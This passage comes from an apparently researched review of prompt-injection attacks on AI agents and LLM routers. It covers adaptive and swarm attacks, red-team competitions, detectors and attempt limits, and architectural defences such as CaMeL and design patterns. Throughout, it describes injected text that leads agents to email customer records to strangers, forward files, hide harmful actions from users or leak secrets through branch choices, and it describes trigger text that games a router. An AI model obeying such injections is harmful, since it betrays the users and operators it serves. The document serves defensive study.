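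None of the twelve defences paraphrases text, cuts out suspect passages or protects a router. The evidence for defences that do comes from smaller tests by their own designers. In one of these tests, 26% to 32% of queries reached the strong model despite RerouteGuard.

### Human attackers

More than 500 people entered a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that the search program also attacked, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the program had one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

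The contest is less useful for measuring how much a filter helps. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9% without it. The filter is very unlikely to have made the model easier to hijack, so the difference probably reflects who tried each challenge and what they had already learned.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker often wouldn't have.

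Despite Opus 4.5's low attack success rate, people found at least one working attack in 13 of its 37 scenarios over some 12,000 attempts. The attacks that beat Opus, the strongest model, also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, and has since opened a bug bounty on agents in commercial use, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but those attacks are also a fixed list once researchers reuse them on new models.

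### Later tests

Other teams have found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* used coding assistants to read the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence and then write attacks, which raised success rates by up to 50–60%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on a small Qwen model. All three had low attack success rates on 420 fixed cases, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The study ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, which explains part of the gap.

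*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tried more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep a secret. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

A defence can also survive an adaptive test because the attacker was weak. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against fixed rules. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get past Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. An attacker could have kept using the standard attacks, so the lower figure shows that the new attack was poor. Narisetty and colleagues tried a single template on a small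 model and say that stronger attacks remain untested.

The latest version of *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is the closest that designers of the twelve defences have come to replying to Nasr and colleagues. It reports better resistance than an earlier method to fixed attacks and to adaptive ones found with a gradient-based search. Nasr and colleagues had beaten the defence with a different search, in which a language model rewrites the injection, so the gradient results don't address that attack. Chen and colleagues call their method "an initial step" and don't claim to have solved the problem.

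#### A swarm of attacking agents

The strongest recent challenge to the newest models comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) assigned 16 agents to each injection, in eight teams of two. Each agent could test 20 versions, for a total of 320, and the agents shared notes and a ranking of the best attempts.

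The injections asked for harmless but irrelevant actions. For example, when a user books a tutoring session, the injected text gets the agent to record a blood pressure reading. A model can't pass this test by recognising a typical crime, so it has to follow the user's instructions and ignore those in other text. Attack success rates are therefore likely to be higher than they would be for theft or sabotage.

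With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the swarm succeeded in 34% of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon itself, and in at least 90% against each of the six other models. Within 150 queries, the Argon attacker succeeded against Argon 13% of the time, while three weaker Gemini models never did, so a test with any of those three as the attacker would have found no successful attacks on Argon.

Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models. A smaller test left those defences on and used AgentDojo's malicious goals and a different attacking model. With about 25 queries per scenario, the swarm succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. An existing open-source attack succeeded in 2.

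### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, by the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A defence that makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed thus forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts.

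Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack beat Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100. As with Opus 4.6, it overestimates because some targets are much harder than others. If half the scenarios have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half can't be broken, the average chance per attempt is 1%, but 100 attempts succeed in only 43% of scenarios.

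A detector normally gives identical text the same score each time, so sending a blocked message a thousand times counts as one attempt. Repetition helps an attacker only against the model behind the detector, because that model's replies vary.

An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. The swarm succeeded against Argon in 13 of 100 scenarios during its first 150 queries, then in 21 of the remaining 87 during the next 170. Its chance of success per query rose by about three-quarters, even though it had already succeeded in the easiest scenarios.

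Limits on attempts stop attackers before they can learn much about the defence. If an operator suspends an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance each time has a 9.6% chance overall, though using ten accounts raises it to 63%. The limit doesn't apply to attempts the operator never sees, and anyone can test drafts against a downloaded detector. In an indirect attack, the attacker may also plant one injection on a page that thousands of people's agents read, and each agent that reads it makes a new attempt from an innocent user's account.

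### What an imperfect filter is good for

Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as part of a defence, because they are easy to install and they stop unsophisticated attackers. In their tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the filters raised the median number of queries per successful attack from 13 to between 21 and 46. VentureBeat reports a larger effect for Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, where Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of a single adaptive attempt from 7.03% to 2.09%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 33 rather than 10 for an even chance of success.

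That cost deters some attackers more than others. A customer who wants a strong model's answers cheaply will give up once finding a trigger costs more than it saves, but someone trying to steal a company's files may be willing to pay for thousands of attempts.

Filters also stop copied attacks. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, one person's template, with small changes, accounted for 63 of the successful attacks in their benchmark and worked on nine models. A filter that recognised the template would have blocked them all, including any sent by people who had found it online and couldn't have written their own. The person who wrote the template would have needed a new one.

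A filter also records what it flags, so an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to be noticed. If a detector catches half of all hostile attempts independently, the chance of making ten without being flagged is 0.5^10, or 0.1%. A single flag is weak evidence when most flagged queries come from honest users, but several from one account are stronger evidence. With a false positive rate of 2.5%, an honest user who sends 20 queries would have five or more flagged only about once in 9,000 cases. That also assumes independence, which can fail because someone who writes about computer security for a living might set off the detector every day. An operator should therefore have a person review such an account before suspending it. If the flagged text came from a web page, the operator can block that page for every user.

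## Limiting what a misled router or agent can do

An operator can assume that some hostile text will get past every cleaner and detector, and limit the damage that text can do. Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because hostile text can make a language model stop enforcing a rule.

### Routing on information the user doesn't write

Elbakoury and colleagues recommend that a router base its decisions on validated metadata, such as the user's account tier and the task type that the application declares. Operators can also list kinds of request that must always go to the strong model. For example, a support page might have separate forms for tracking an order and disputing a charge. Each form sends its own label, which no trigger in the customer's message can change. A customer can still pick the wrong form to get the better model, so the application should check what it can, such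 as whether the disputed charge exists. Elbakoury and colleagues did not test this approach.

A router that ignores the text can't distinguish hard questions from easy ones of the same type. The loss may be small, because some routers that read the text gain little from it. In a test by Elbakoury and colleagues on 2,500 new questions, a trained router got 96.28% right, and choosing models at random for the same cost got 96.32%. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) compared two routers with random choice on about 36,500 benchmark prompts. RouteLLM's accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower than random choice at the same budget, and the accuracy of notdiamond-0001, an open router, was 1.1 points higher. A router that perfectly predicted which model would answer correctly would have gained 14 to 17 points, so operators with a much better router would give up more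 by ignoring the text.

### Spending limits and thresholds for each user

An operator whose router reads the query text can limit how often each user gets the strong model. Shafran and colleagues suggest identifying users whose queries go to the strong model unusually often and giving them their own thresholds. If a trigger raises all of a user's scores, the router raises that user's threshold until the usual share of their queries goes to the strong model again. The user can still choose which queries get the better answers by adding the trigger only to those that matter most.

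Some honest users ask harder questions, and the router can't set a sensible threshold until it has processed enough of a user's queries. Shafran and colleagues mainly object that an attacker can open many accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. In the extreme case, each query comes from a new account with no history.

Chen tested strict limits on real chatbot traffic, although the aim was to hide users' interests from people who can see routing logs. Sending exactly half of every user's queries to the strong model kept only 23% of RouteLLM's estimated benefit over random routing. It raised the share of strong-model answers by at least 47 percentage points for 5% of users and lowered it by at least as much for another 5%. Because the benefit is the router's own estimate, the loss in actual answer quality could be much smaller. Looser limits should also reduce the benefit less.

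An operator can enforce a spending limit without knowing why an account is expensive. How well the limit protects against a Sybil attack depends on the price of a new account. In the earlier example, a customer saved 2 cents each time a trigger got a query routed to the strong model. If a new account allows 20 such queries, it is worth 40 cents to the attacker. The attack would be profitable if accounts were free, but not if each one required a phone check that cost the attacker 50 cents.

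An attacker who only wants to run up the operator's bill doesn't need to make a profit. A cap on total spending limits that damage, but the attacker can then use up the budget and leave honest users with the weak model. Separate allowances for established customers would protect them. Chen notes that some routing services offer spending limits for each access key, but did not test them.

### One safety standard for every model

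Rerouting a request doesn't make the system less safe if all the models refuse harmful requests equally often. An operator can therefore require every model in the pool to pass the same safety test, including models used only when another is unavailable.

Even without an attacker, a router can send sensitive requests to the cheap model. In Chen's data, RouteLLM sent requests involving harassment or self-harm to the strong model 19 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length, and sent sexual requests there 10 points more often. A person asking about self-harm is therefore more likely to get an answer from the cheap model, so that model has to handle such questions well.

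Passing a test on known kinds of harmful request doesn't guarantee good behaviour on new ones. Bhatti and Vaddina picked the safest of 44 models using some categories of harmful request and tested it on the others. The chosen model gave harmful answers 11.3% of the time, although in every test group at least one model gave none. An answer counted as harmful if either of two automated judges flagged it. With one judge alone, the gap between the chosen model and the best one was only 1.2 percentage points.

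A strict standard can also make a system less useful. The least harmful model in that pool refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. An operator should therefore set a maximum rate of needless refusals alongside the maximum rate of harmful answers.

### What a router can do about injections

Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that even a perfect router could reduce harm on AgentDojo by at most two percentage points if it commits to a model before an injection arrives. Their closest estimate was a reduction of 1.8 points compared with using a single model chosen on separate data.

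This limit is low partly because the safest model in the benchmark almost never fails, which leaves a router little to improve. A fair comparison was also limited to the 478 of 7,735 scenarios that all 28 configurations had run, and these all used the same kind of attack. A router might save more if its models had different weaknesses, but the researchers found no suitable dataset for testing this. The limit also doesn't cover systems that change models partway through a task.

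Defences made a much larger difference than routing in the same benchmark. On GPT-4o, the strongest defence cut the rate of harm from 47.7% to 6.8% for the same kind of attack.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two language models, one with tools and one without. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and tell Bob that a meeting starts at 3 pm:

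1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the chat, extracts the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the chat messages and stores them in a variable. The planning model never sees them.
3. The program gives the messages to a second language model, called the quarantined model, and asks for an email address. This model has no tools.
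4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. Values computed from the address inherit its tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags of all the inputs. It then allows or denies the call.

If a chat message contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return a value for the program to use. The program has no step for forwarding files, and the instruction never reaches the planning model. An attacker could still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. To catch this, a policy can use the tags to block anything from being sent to an address that came from an untrusted message.

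The same policy would block the legitimate request, since Bob's real address came from the chat too. An operator could instead have the user confirm such an address or look it up in a trusted contact list.

#### What the separation leaves open

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses these designs formally. With a fixed plan, an injection can't add a tool call, but it can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

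Tags can also miss information that leaks through a program's choices. Suppose a plan sends "yes" if the quarantined model returns 1 and "no" otherwise. Both words come from the trusted program, so neither has an untrusted or private tag. An injection can tell the quarantined model to return 1 only if a secret number in the user's notes is 1. Anyone who sees the message learns something about the secret number. To prevent this, the system has to track the values that influenced the choice of branch as well as those that went into the message.

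CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, so its planning model read the injected instruction and added the email to its plan.

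Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving planner sees only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The gain over separate CaMeLs was tiny on the benchmark, although the Slack example shows the weakness is real. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on tool inputs, so these results come only from fixing the plans in advance.

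#### How much work still gets done

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks, with no attacks, and it completed 49. On 22 others, the model's plan didn't do what the user wanted, and most of the remaining 26 failed because a policy blocked the plan. The researchers didn't run the same model without CaMeL, so it isn't clear how many of the failures CaMeL caused. Better planning models should produce fewer plans that miss what the user wanted. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that the performance loss from multi-CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest ones. CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that use only prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

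CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks a plan before any tool runs and sends it back to the planning model for repair if it breaks a rule. It can enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before a refund, whereas CaMeL's own policies check one tool call at a time. In a test with seven unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had designed the plans to break rules that CaMeL can't naturally express.

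None of these figures comes from a system in commercial use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) discusses how companies could adopt the design. It recommends replacing the restricted Python with a language made for security, because Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove where information can flow.

### Six design patterns

An operator doesn't need all of CaMeL to apply its main idea. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to achieve this, at least in part:

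| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Get the wrong action chosen from the list, if the text is in the request |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
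| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools refers to untrusted values by name only, and a model without tools reads them | Change those values |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change the values the program uses |
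| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes a reply from the results | Influence the action, but not the wording of the reply |

The patterns protect an agent by limiting its flexibility. A fixed plan doesn't suit a task in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss such trade-offs for ten applications but don't measure them.

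An attack can also succeed using only the steps in a fixed plan. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to reply to a message with the information the sender requested. The plan must let the assistant search the user's mail and send a reply. If the sender is an attacker, hidden text in the message can make the assistant look up something confidential and put it in the reply as invisible characters. The user could read the draft and approve it without noticing.

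*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using a language model to improve each injection based only on whether earlier versions had worked. Most defences either prevented a lot of useful work or let attacks through, but those that restrict an agent's actions generally held up better. On GPT-4o-mini, five defences stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but the improved attacks got past all of them except Progent, which applies rules to tool calls. The detector PIGuard, for example, stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the improved ones. This is better evidence for Progent than the single weak template that Narisetty and colleagues tried, though the search for stronger injections was still small.

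Attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained instead of naming an action. No one can write a restrictive plan for such a request without reading the document first.

### Policies that nothing enforced

Bhatti and Vaddina also examined four restrictions on an agent's actions: asking the user to confirm, denying network access, auditing code and checking the plan a second time. They applied each restriction to the same 130 episodes, in which agents had loaded skills designed to steal information. An automated judge found no successful attacks under any of the four restrictions.

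This is much weaker evidence than it seems. When the researchers matched these episodes with undefended runs under the same conditions, only 10 were informative. Zero successes in 10 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. In some episodes, the model under attack was also the judge, so its judgments may have been lenient.

The released data contain no software that enforced the policies. The records show no blocked actions, but 86 of the 520 defended episodes mention the policy, and none of the 1,342 undefended ones do. The agents may have recognised the attacks and declined, and an attacker can make GPT-5.4 less likely to recognise an attack by choosing a different template. Bhatti and Vaddina conclude that developers should enforce such policies outside the model's input, as CaMeL does.

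### A support system with a router and an email tool

Suppose a shop's support system receives messages and attachments from customers. A router chooses a cheap or an expensive model to handle each message, and the chosen model can look up orders, issue refunds and send email. One customer adds trigger text to every question so that the router picks the expensive model. Another forwards a courier's document without knowing that it contains an instruction to email recent orders to a stranger.

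CaMeL relies on the user's request being trustworthy, but here the user may be the attacker. The shop therefore has to limit what each customer's session can do, regardless of the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest keeping other customers' data out of reach for the whole session. The email tool can take the recipient from the customer's account, so the model can't enter another address. These rules don't depend on recognising hostile text.

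| Limit | What an attacker can still do | What cleaning or detection adds |
|---|---|---|
| The router uses only the form's label and the account tier | Pick a form that leads to the expensive model | Nothing for routing |
| The router scores the text, but each account has an allowance | Use up the allowance, then open another account | Fewer upgrades within the allowance, and a record of suspicious accounts |
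| Both models meet the same safety standard | Try to jailbreak either model | Some protection against jailbreaks |
| A session can open only that customer's records | Get wrong information about those records | Fewer wrong answers |
| Email goes only to the address on file | Send the customer a misleading message | Fewer misleading messages |
| Staff approve large refunds | Submit a plausible but false claim | Fewer false claims for staff to check |

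With these limits in place, the courier's instruction can't get the orders to a stranger, whether or not a cleaner removes it. Cleaning still helps protect what the email says. For example, a document could make the agent tell the customer to pay a delivery fee into the attacker's bank account. The email would go to the right person from the shop's real address, so no rule about recipients would stop it. Staff could avoid this by writing all payment instructions as fixed templates, but the agent could then no longer answer unusual questions about payments.

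In an invented example, an agent receives 1,000 hostile attachments and would follow 10% of them if they weren't cleaned, producing 100 misleading emails. A cleaner that removes 95% of the injections might reduce this to five. No orders would be sent to strangers in either case. Five is probably too low, because an injection that looks enough like ordinary business to get past a cleaner may also be more likely to fool the agent.

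*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* provides the closest published measurement. It tested three layers of defence on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. The first layer screens the user's message, the second marks retrieved documents as having less authority than the operator's instructions, and the third checks the reply before the user sees it. Together they cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single-layer defence in the comparison cut it to 38.6%. The three layers together wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless inputs and typically added about 0.06 seconds.

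Attacks still succeeded 11.3% of the time, even though the tests left out suffixes tuned with gradients. All three layers try to recognise or discourage hostile text, but none removes the system's ability to do something harmful. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that only answers questions. If the same system could email any address, a successful attack could steal customer records, and the shop would do better to restrict the recipient than to add a fourth filter.
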